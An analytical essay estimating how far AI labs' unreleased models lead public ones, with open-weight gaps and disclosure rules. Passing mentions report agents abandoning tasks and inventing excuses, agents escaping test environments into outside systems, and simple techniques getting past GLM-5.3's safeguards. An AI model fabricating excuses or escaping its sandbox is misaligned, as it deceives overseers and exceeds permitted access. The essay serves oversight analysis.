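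Any comparison with public models also depends on its date. METR published the report on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment window closed and 92 days after it opened. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in between. Even if the internal models were no better than the public models available in May, they could have been two to three months ahead of public models when METR tested them, which is 2.5 to 3.5 ECI points at the recent rate of progress.

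The size of the lead also depends on whether "public" means on sale or only documented. Anyone could read about Claude Mythos Preview from 7 April, but Anthropic did not put it on general sale. In May, an equally capable internal model would have had no lead over documented models, but it would still have been ahead of the Anthropic models on general sale.

### What inside information is worth

Buck's estimate of 2.5 months comes from a thought experiment. He imagines a crystal ball that shows him everything he would know *n* months from now, and asks what value of *n* would make it as useful for helping AI go well as a job at a frontier lab and the private information that comes with it. His median guess is 2.5, and the lab employees he asked had a similar median view.

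A job at a lab would probably teach a less connected outsider more than it would teach Buck, who hears industry rumours and often talks to researchers at the labs. An employee would learn the secrets of only one lab, and not all of those, because labs restrict some information even among their own staff. Still, Buck thinks that becoming a technical employee would close more than half of the information gap between a researcher like him and the lab's chief executive.

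Buck's figure does not measure the capability gap. He gives most weight to knowing how labs train their models to behave, how they prevent misuse, and whether people inside them would make good decisions under pressure. He considers early knowledge of what models can do important but secondary. He gives least weight to secrets about algorithms, partly because open-weight models, whose developers publish much of their method, are not far behind.

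Information and capability can also reach the public at different times. Outsiders could read test results for Mythos Preview six weeks after Anthropic's staff first used it, but they waited fifteen weeks to use a model of the same class. If a lab instead sells its best model on the day the model is finished, the capability gap is zero, but customers still don't know how the lab trained it.

People who have a model early may still not understand it. Buck recalls that the public's reaction to ChatGPT surprised even the people who had worked on it.

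Buck expected competition to shrink insiders' advantage at first, but thought the advantage could later grow much larger if one lab gained a secure lead. Even quick releases might not keep outsiders informed, because labs increasingly sell finished applications, such as coding agents, which have higher profit margins and reveal less about the underlying model. Buck also worries that outsiders could stop hearing gossip. Disclosure rules help keep outsiders informed, and he cites California's SB 53, under which labs report to a state office every three months on the risks from models they use internally.

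### Converting time horizons into months

Ryan Greenblatt, who also works at Redwood Research, estimated the difference in capability. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he guessed that at the start of April the best public models had an 80% time horizon of "a bit over an hour" and the best internal models "a bit below 2 hours". He gave no supporting arguments for these best guesses and warned that some claims in the post would certainly be wrong.

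The hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR estimates how long human experts need for each task, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 80%, or 50% for the more commonly quoted figure.

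If time horizons double every D months, they grow by a factor of 2^(m/D) in m months. A model whose horizon is R times as long as another's is therefore ahead by:

lead in months = D × log₂ R

Greenblatt's wording allows a range of ratios. If "a bit over an hour" means 65 minutes and "a bit below 2 hours" means 110, the ratio is about 1.7, or 0.77 doublings (log₂ 1.7). The lead is then about 3 months if horizons double every 4 months, and a little over 5 months if they double every 7 months, METR's original estimate from March 2025.

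In January, METR (2026) revised that estimate using a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 197 days for models since 2019. The shorter figure suits April 2026 better because it describes recent progress, and it puts the lead at 100 days, or 3.3 months. Both figures are for 50% horizons, but METR finds very similar trends at 80%. The pace had not obviously slowed by November, when some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

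| Internal horizon ÷ public horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Every 131 days | Every 197 days | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (75 and 105 minutes) | 1.9 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 months | 3.4 months |
| 1.7 (65 and 110 minutes) | 3.1 months | 3.3 months | 5.0 months | 5.4 months |
| 2.0 (upper limit of the wording) | 4.0 months | 4.3 months | 6.5 months | 7.0 months |

Some errors in time horizons have little effect on the estimated lead of internal models over public ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. A systematic error in the human times could make horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR's human times are all too long, the horizons of internal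 and public models are too long by a similar factor, so their ratio stays about the same.

Random error in a single model's score is much more serious. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, which is 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress at the recent pace. That is almost five times the lead that Greenblatt's guess implies. The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 could already solve some of METR's hardest tasks, which left METR little evidence for an upper limit. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 80% horizons that Greenblatt used are shorter and so less affected by this ceiling, but he was still guessing at the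 internal model's horizon.

The conversion also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

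This probably makes the estimate of 3.3 months a little low. GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, so the average doubling time since then includes the range where doublings were easier. Greenblatt's one-to-two-hour range is in the harder part, where a doubling would take longer if underlying ability had improved at a constant rate. But if progress sped up during the same years, as Epoch AI's index suggests, METR's trend for recent models would not be too fast.

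### The unreleased models of autumn 2026

Greenblatt published his guess shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though he already knew the model existed. How much the announcement should change his estimate depends on which index is used. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend of the company's earlier models. That trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of it. But Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's index were on trend. Anthropic's version probably uses more benchmarks, including internal ones, so it may detect improvements that public benchmarks miss. It may also favour the skills Anthropic trains for.

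The public got a Mythos-class model in June. Anthropic then built Models 2, 3 and 4, and finished training the first of these, Model 2, in July. Model 2 was therefore between 97 and 127 days old on 5 November, when METR published its assessment of Anthropic. If Rodriguez was right that no public model had matched Model 2 by early November, the public was at least 3.2 months behind Anthropic, which is close to the figure from Greenblatt's guess for April.

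At the faster pace METR estimated for Anthropic, the same lag in months now meant nearly twice as large a gap in capability. Four days after METR's report, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which may have closed part of the gap.

Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain with the company's best internal model, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. This is weak evidence for a twofold difference between the models, because the figures come from informal Slack polls and staff had since had more time to learn how to use AI in their work.

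METR had much more information than these polls provide. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's estimate of the acceleration rose slightly once it included such models, but this does not show how large the capability gap is. The estimate is a slope fitted to a year of results, and the rise is within its margin of error.

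The assessment suggested that inside information had become more valuable. thezvi noted that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Buck's crystal ball, which shows only what outsiders eventually learn, would not necessarily have helped, because Anthropic may never publish the evidence it removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to the removed evidence, but wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain about what it meant.

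METR's newer capability results do not update the comparison, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) covers only public models. METR had tentatively planned to repeat its four-company exercise in late 2026, which would provide a more current comparison.

### Why the gap differs by skill

A single figure in months hides large differences between kinds of work, as Greenblatt's other guesses for April 2026 show.

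| Kind of task | What the best AI could do, in Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, at 80% reliability | Just under 2 hours of human work |
| Engineering tasks sampled from inside Anthropic | Match a company engineer half the time on 5-hour tasks |
| Tasks that are easy and cheap to check | Often many months of work by top experts, sometimes years, at high computing cost |
| Tasks that are very hard to check, such as original forecasting | Comparatively little progress |

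Reinforcement learning explains much of this pattern, because it needs a reward that a computer can calculate. Software can run a program or check a formal proof thousands of times, but nobody can quickly score a choice of research direction whose results take a year to appear. Public models showed the same pattern on METR's November tasks. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

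A lab that has just finished a round of reinforcement learning may therefore have an internal model far ahead in coding and mathematics but barely ahead in judgement. Suppose time horizons double every 4 months in coding and every 12 months in tasks that need judgement. With a three-month lead, the internal model's horizon would be 2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7 times as long as the public model's in coding, but only 2^(3/12) ≈ 1.2 times as long in tasks that need judgement.

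METR's data on other domains suggest that the real differences may be smaller. METR found similar exponential trends in several of them, although the time horizons were much longer in some than in others. If the horizons in two domains double at the same rate, a lead of a given number of months multiplies both by the same factor. An increase from 30 to 50 minutes in one domain would then represent the same lead in months as an increase from 6 to 10 hours in another, even if the second made a much greater practical difference.

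Better pretraining can spread the improvement across more skills. Greenblatt expected much of the gain in Mythos and in Spud, an OpenAI model then in development, to come from larger or better pretraining, so he thought people would notice it most in skills that reinforcement learning had helped less. A newly pretrained model could therefore have its largest lead over public models in areas where the previous internal model had hardly any.

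Unreleased models also have less room to outperform public ones at work that AI already does well. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, so a perfect model could raise that rate by only 21 percentage points. The agents succeeded at 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models, so a perfect model could raise that rate by 75 points.

Labs can widen the gap in some subjects by blocking abilities in the public version, as Anthropic did for biology and hacking in Fable 5. They can also use far more computing power on each task. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, estimated that AI companies have something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. The estimate is rough, but it means a lab could get much better results than its customers even from the same model.

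### When staff don't use the strongest model

A model can set a record in research and still be of little use to the people who built it, because it may be slow, expensive, poor at using the company's tools, or unfinished. OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model performed at gold-medal level in mathematics, but that ability is little help to an engineer who needs to fix a data pipeline.

Cost alone can keep a better model out of everyday work. Suppose a research model completes 60% of a certain kind of task at $200 an attempt, while the usual model completes 50% at $10. Each success costs about $333 with the research model and $20 with the usual one. Staff would sensibly save the research model for problems the cheaper one cannot solve. The capability gap would be real but would hardly affect most of the lab's work.

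The most impressive results also often depend on special arrangements. Greenblatt wrote that completing very long tasks required a great deal of computing power and partly custom software to coordinate many AI agents. The agents sometimes settled on false conclusions, gave helpers poor instructions, or abandoned a task and made up an excuse. A person who knew little about the project could help substantially by noticing some of these mistakes. A lab may accept these requirements and failures when working on a famous conjecture, but not when making a routine change to its code.

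Useful models also take time to change how people work. Greenblatt estimated that AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast by April. He credited better models, better tools, and staff who had learned to use them. Overall AI progress was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is just one part of research, which also needs computing power for experiments. An internal model three months ahead on a benchmark would not have immediately put the lab's research three months ahead.

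Safety concerns can also limit a lab's own use of its models. OpenAI temporarily suspended staff access to its long-running model, which Tarre identifies as the one behind the unit distance result. During the suspension, its researchers could not use one of the strongest mathematical systems in the world.

Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily when they could have chosen a released model instead. This is good evidence that Model 2 was more useful in practice than the released models.

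## What the lag means for forecasting which lab is ahead

Most rankings of AI labs compare publicly available models. People use those rankings to forecast which lab will make the next big advance or be the first to automate its own research, but both depend on the models inside the labs. If one lab's unreleased models are further ahead of its products than another lab's are, the public ranking can put the two labs in the wrong order.

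To correct for this, place every model on a single scale that counts months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. Let P₁ be the position of lab A's best public model, and let I₁ be A's internal advantage, meaning how many months further along its best unreleased model is. If A has nothing better than what it sells, I₁ is zero. P₂ and I₂ are the same quantities for lab B. A's true lead is then:

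(P₁ + I₁) − (P₂ + I₂) = (P₁ − P₂) + I₁ − I₂

In words:

true lead = public lead + the leader's internal advantage − the rival's internal advantage

In a hypothetical example, lab A's best public model is 2 months ahead of lab B's. A's best internal model is 1 month ahead of its public one, while B's is 4 months ahead. A's true lead is 2 + 1 − 4 = −1 months, so B is ahead by a month even though A comes first on every public leaderboard.

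The public lead of one lab over another is distorted only by the difference in how far each lab is ahead of its own products. If both are 3 months ahead, or both are 10 months ahead, the public lead is correct. A longer lag that affects all labs equally therefore makes public models a worse guide to the state of AI, but not to which lab is ahead.

The internal advantage is the capability gap expressed in months, not the age of an unreleased model, so a mediocre model left unreleased for half a year gives a lab no advantage. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 ECI points a year, a 3-point lead equals about 2.6 months. A lab that improves faster than that rate gains more from the same calendar lag.

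A lab's public lead is easier to measure than its internal lead. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* describes a website that compares ECI scores with release dates. One of the site's charts can show how many months each of OpenAI's frontier models was ahead of or behind Anthropic at the same score. Charts based on release dates don't show the leads that labs hold internally.

### Why the newest public leader may be behind

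Release timing alone can reverse a ranking. For example, two equally good labs, A and B, might each finish a model every four months, with B always two months after A. If each model is slightly better than the other lab's previous one, and both labs release their models two months after finishing them, the lab with the best public model will always be behind internally.

When lab A releases a model, it takes the public lead by two months. On the same day, lab B finishes a better one, so B is two months ahead internally. Two months later, B releases that model and takes the public lead, just as A finishes its next one, so the public leader is always the lab that is behind internally. If both labs waited four months instead of two to release a finished model, the public and internal rankings would always agree.

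Real schedules are less regular, but labs tend to reach the top of a leaderboard by releasing a new model. The leader's internal advantage is then often near its smallest, while that of a rival about to release is near its largest. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 eight days before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. A ranking made between those dates compared Anthropic's newest model with one that OpenAI was about to replace.

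### How often the correction changes the order

Outsiders rarely know either lab's internal advantage, so the best they can do is a probability. Assume that both labs have the same average advantage, that each lab's true advantage varies around it with a standard deviation of 2 months, and that the two vary independently. The standard deviation of the difference is:

√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 months

A public lead of 2 months is only 0.71 of these standard deviations above zero. Assuming a normal distribution, there is about a 24% chance that the rival is really ahead.

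| Public lead | Rival ahead, if each lab's standard deviation is 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 month | 24% | 36% | 41% |
| 2 months | 8% | 24% | 32% |
| 4 months | 0.2% | 8% | 17% |
| 6 months | Under 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

The 2 months is an assumption, though not an outlandish one. In spring 2026, the best internal models were plausibly two to five months ahead of public ones. If that range covers one standard deviation on each side of the average, the standard deviation is 1.5 months and the chance of a reversal is 17%.

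The assumption that both labs have the same average lag is harder to defend. If the rival holds its models back a month longer on average, a public lead of 2 months means an expected internal lead of only 1 month, and the chance that the rival is ahead rises to 36%. The two labs' lags may also be correlated. If the same pressures lengthen or shorten both, for example because both labs have to go through a government review, the errors partly cancel. With equal average lags, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the chance that the rival is ahead from 24% to 16%.

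The evidence about real labs consists mostly of minimums, and the difference between two minimums doesn't show which lab has the larger internal advantage. By 5 November 2026, Anthropic had held its Model 2 for at least 3.2 months, apparently without any public model matching it. OpenAI had held the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof for at least 2 months and had released nothing known to match it. Anthropic's minimum is 1.2 months longer, but if its true advantage was 4 months and OpenAI's was 5, both minimums would still be correct, and correcting for the lag would favour OpenAI by a month.

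### How far behind open-weight models are

The same correction applies to open-weight models. Estimates of how far they trail closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service, are almost always based on released models alone. These estimates vary widely even without accounting for unreleased models.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It averaged how long open-weight models took to reach each ECI score after the first model of any kind had reached it. The average gap in scores was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The gap sometimes closed completely. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for example, was about level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

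Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up with another model once its score was not significantly lower. By that standard, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model had trailed the frontier by an average of 4 months since January. For each day in that period, it looked for the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. It tested significance by recalculating the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores. An open-weight model counted as level with an older frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

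The rule for catching up is generous, because a model that is probably worse can still meet it. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the gap grew to 6 months. The vertical gap, which does not depend on the rule, was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the frontier takes almost 7 months to gain 8 points, so the stricter figure seems closer to what most people mean by being behind. The estimate's rise from 3 months to 4 is weak evidence that the gap widened, since 4 lies well inside the earlier interval and the method changed.

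Ihle (2026) compared 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are not available to developers. Ihle set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 reached in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

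This method measures only gaps that have already closed, so it can show how long past leads lasted but not how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed ones.

The most likely reason for the difference between public and private benchmarks is that developers of open-weight models prepare more for the public ones, deliberately or by accident. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, China's leading open labs presumably focus slightly more on benchmarks than the closed American labs do, because they want to appear close behind. The newsletter also describes their models as strong and says overfitting to benchmarks cannot explain all of their success. Part of the gap on private benchmarks could come from the testing itself, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup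 can lower the scores.

The gap is much smaller on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines several tests. Using that index, yaroslavvb found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that recent open-weight leaders were about 2 to 3.5 months behind. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Zhipu AI, matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. On the same index, DeepSeek V3 had been 9.8 months behind in December 2024.

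### Cybersecurity estimates

Researchers estimate the gap between open-weight and frontier models separately for hacking, because it determines how long defenders have before attackers can download a model with similar ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

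AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at all four levels of difficulty. AISI also ran the models through simulated attacks on computer networks. In one, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI considered the simulations weaker evidence because it had only a few, and a model can get stuck because of poor long-term planning rather than poor hacking skills.

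CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

Its successor, GLM-5.3, was the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber version of the ECI in October 2026. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. AISI's estimate used different tests, so this result does not show that the gap had grown since then. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, gives a gap of about 7 months on an unrelated skill, reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

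| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index, recent open-weight leaders | 2–3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months, 7 points |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 with a stricter rule), 8 points |
| Ihle, May 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
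| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber version of the ECI | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Ihle, May 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

### Why these gaps are probably too small

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its May figure may understate the true gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and the release lag can keep the best closed models out of its index. The index covers only models with enough public benchmark results, and leading closed labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

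If the leading closed lab's internal models are 3 months ahead of its public ones and the open-weight lab's are 1 month ahead, the correction formula turns a measured gap of 4 months into 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 months. The result is 8 months with Epoch AI's stricter rule and 11 months with the middle of Ihle's range for private benchmarks.

Claude Mythos Preview is a real example. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues compared it with GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) and found that both models were strong at building complete software exploits without human help. They describe similar abilities, not equal scores, and they work at Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI. CAISI had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 by 17 September, so the model existed by then.

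| Starting date at Anthropic | Time until 17 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 24 February, first internal use of Mythos Preview | 205 days (6.7 months) |
| 7 April, announcement and limited access | 163 days (5.4 months) |
| 9 June, Claude Fable 5 on general sale | 100 days (3.3 months) |

Someone who compared only products on general sale would measure the lag from Fable 5's June release and get less than half the lag measured from Anthropic's first internal use. Even the June date overstates public access, because Fable 5's classifiers blocked most of its hacking ability for ordinary users.

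The developer of an open-weight model may also have something better, which would make the true gap smaller. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 and GPT-5 scored 150.0, so one could infer very little from the open-weight model about what OpenAI had. Developers can also release a model's weights after the model itself. When AISI published its estimate in July 2026, it was still waiting to test Kimi K3, whose weights were due at the end of the month.

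A lab known only for open-weight models is still unlikely to be ahead internally. If the measured gap is 4 months and each lab's release lag has a standard deviation of 2 months, the chance is about 8%. With a gap of 6 months, it is 2%. Uncertainty about the lag affects estimates of how far behind such labs are much more than it affects whether they are judged to be behind. OpenAI and Anthropic often release public models within weeks of each other, so the same uncertainty can easily affect the estimate of which one is ahead.

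### Research lead, product lead and access to the best tools

A lab can be ahead in three ways that people often treat as one. It has a research lead if its strongest model is better than anyone else's, whether or not it is for sale. It has a product lead if it offers customers a better model than its rivals do. It is ahead in access to tools if its staff can use better tools than other people can, whoever built them. The correction formula estimates the research lead. Public leaderboards are meant to show the product lead, and neither measures access to tools.

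Leaderboards do not always show which lab has the best available product. In late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, two weeks after Google released its predecessor, Argon. Carbon was open only to selected users (Artificial Analysis, October 2026, "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..."), and thezvi noted in *AI #192* that readers could not use it and might have to wait weeks. The score was evidence that Google was strong in research but not that it led in products, since most customers still had to choose between Argon and other labs' models. It also did not prove that Google led in research, because the index compared Carbon with other labs' public models rather than their internal ones.

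Access to tools depends on what a lab can buy as well as what it has built. A lab that trails in research can use the leader's public model, so its staff have whichever is better, that model or their own best internal one:

gap in tools = leader's best internal model − the better of (follower's best internal model, leader's best public model)

Suppose the leader's internal model is at month 13 on the common scale, its public model is at month 10, and the follower's best internal model is at month 8. The leader is 5 months ahead in research but only 3 months ahead in tools, because the follower's staff can use the month-10 model. The gap in tools here cannot exceed the gap between the leader's internal and public models, however far behind the follower's own research is. If the leader delays its releases, the gap in tools grows even though neither lab's research has changed.

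In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt guessed that at the start of April 2026, AI was speeding up engineering most at Anthropic, less at OpenAI, and much less at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's internal models seemed more useful for this work than OpenAI's, and its staff seemed better at using them. Greenblatt even thought it possible that Anthropic's best public models were more useful for engineering than OpenAI's best internal ones. If so, outsiders using Anthropic's products could have been gaining more speed than OpenAI was from its own unreleased models.

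Google DeepMind could have been another exception. Its own models were substantially worse at coding and at working as agents, but Greenblatt thought most of its staff might have been using Anthropic's models under a deal for computing power. In that case, its engineers' tools would have been much closer to the frontier than its research was.

Greenblatt described the comparison with outsiders only as a possibility, and it concerns engineering rather than research as a whole. A startup with a better coding tool than OpenAI's would still have lacked OpenAI's chips, data and unpublished methods, so it would not have had a research lead. But even if the specific guesses are wrong, an outsider can have better tools than a leading lab's staff whenever another lab's public model is better than the leading lab's internal one.

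A follower cannot always make full use of the leader's product. It may not want to send unpublished research to a competitor, and the leader may block certain uses, as Anthropic does with Fable 5's safeguards on frontier AI development. For blocked uses, a weaker model can be more useful. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but did not work on Claude models with safeguards. An attacker, or a security researcher without approved access, might therefore get more help from GLM-5.3 than from a stronger Claude model whose safeguards block the request.

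### What would make the estimates better

Better information would help most if it came from several labs. In the earlier example, a public lead of 2 months left a 24% chance that the rival was ahead. If disclosure reduced the standard deviation of both labs' internal advantages from 2 months to 1, the chance would fall to 8%. If only one lab disclosed more, the chance would fall to 19%, because the uncertainty about the other lab would remain.

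The easiest improvement would be for every system card to give the date when staff first used the model, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. A series of these dates would show how long each lab usually waits before release and how much the wait varies. But the dates would come out only with the card, so they would show past advantages rather than the current one. A lab might also never publish a card for an internal model such as Anthropic's Model 2.

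Laws and codes already require some reporting on the internal use of models. Charnock and colleagues describe the main duties, and these cover risk, not which lab is ahead.

| Source of information | What it requires | Who sees it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-use dates in system cards | Nothing; the lab decides | The public, when the lab publishes the card | Models without a card |
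| California's SB 53 | A framework that covers risks from internal use; a summary of those risk assessments every three months; reports of critical safety incidents | The public sees the framework; a state office gets the summaries | A set list of facts about each internal model; mandatory outside evaluation |
| New York's RAISE Act | A framework that covers internal use; quarterly risk summaries | The summaries are confidential | Public information on how far internal models are ahead |
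| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | A report on how each model is used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models; reports of serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Which details of internal deployment to give, and what to publish |
| Outside assessment | Whatever access the lab and the assessor agree on | The assessor, and the public if there is a report | Anything the lab withholds |

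SB 53 has the most relevant schedule, since a lab has to report to the state every three months even if it releases nothing. But a lab could meet that duty by explaining why it considers its internal models low-risk, without giving a benchmark score or the date it finished a model. Even if the report included both, only the state would see them, so a regulator might have a good estimate of two labs' internal advantages while forecasters still had to guess.

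Incident reports arrive faster but contain even less information about capability. Under SB 53, a lab has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the EU Code, the deadline is 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. A report might reveal that an unreleased model exists and what it did on one occasion, but even a lab with very capable models would have nothing to report if they caused no incidents.

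It is also unclear how far European rules cover a lab's own testing. In October 2026 the EU's AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped test environments and entered outside systems. Some lawyers think the AI Act's exemption for research and testing applies, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's news digest *Alleged Chinese spies courted Australian officials on LinkedIn* (2026). If they are right, the EU may learn little about models that a lab is still testing.

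Charnock and colleagues propose that labs report whenever their use of internal models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. Labs would publish a general summary and give sensitive details to regulators and trusted outside experts. One of the proposal's four priorities is a broad description of how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models, which is close to the input to the correction formula. They also suggest that labs report scores on a few public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, and the share of internal computing that goes to internal models.

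Their list, however, doesn't include how long each internal model has been in use. They considered asking for this but gave it lower priority than what the models did and how labs monitored them. That is reasonable for a proposal about safety, but it would leave outside forecasters without the date they need to measure a lag.

Under the 90-day limit, a report could be up to three months out of date, which is as long as a typical internal advantage. The requirement to report significant changes would reduce this problem, but the lab would decide which changes are significant.

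Labs have reasons to resist these disclosures. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they could reveal a new training run to competitors well before the model's release, and that news of a lab moving more computing power to internal research could push others to do the same. They suggest rounding the figures or publishing after a short delay. After a three-month delay, the numbers would still be useful for studying how the lag changes, but much less useful for judging which lab is ahead now. Outsiders also couldn't check the reports without access to the models.

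Outside assessment addresses that last problem. *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight* (Linford, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers the same access as employees and had no veto over what they published. But access to one lab cannot show which lab is ahead, and METR's four-company exercise earlier that year deliberately avoided comparing companies. Anthropic's cuts to METR's November assessment also showed that readers may not see the evidence even when assessors have broad access.

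To compare labs, an assessor would need to run the same tests on their internal models at about the same time and repeat them often enough to follow new releases. The assessor would not have to publish all the results. Stating that no lab's internal advantage differed from another's by more than a month would settle most questions about a public lead of two months while revealing little about any one company.

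Such work also depends on government permission. According to anonymous sources cited in ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026), the US government ordered OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to stop sharing models with Britain's AI Security Institute, then restored the institute's access by mid-October. An assessor that loses access for a few weeks can miss an entire release.

More audits of AI companies are planned in the United States, but they may not cover the lag. ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) describes a voluntary accord between President Trump and leading AI companies on internal risk controls and external audits, which Trump called "morally binding". Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. An auditor can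 confirm that a company follows its own risk controls without recording when its staff began using a model or how much better that model is than the one on sale.
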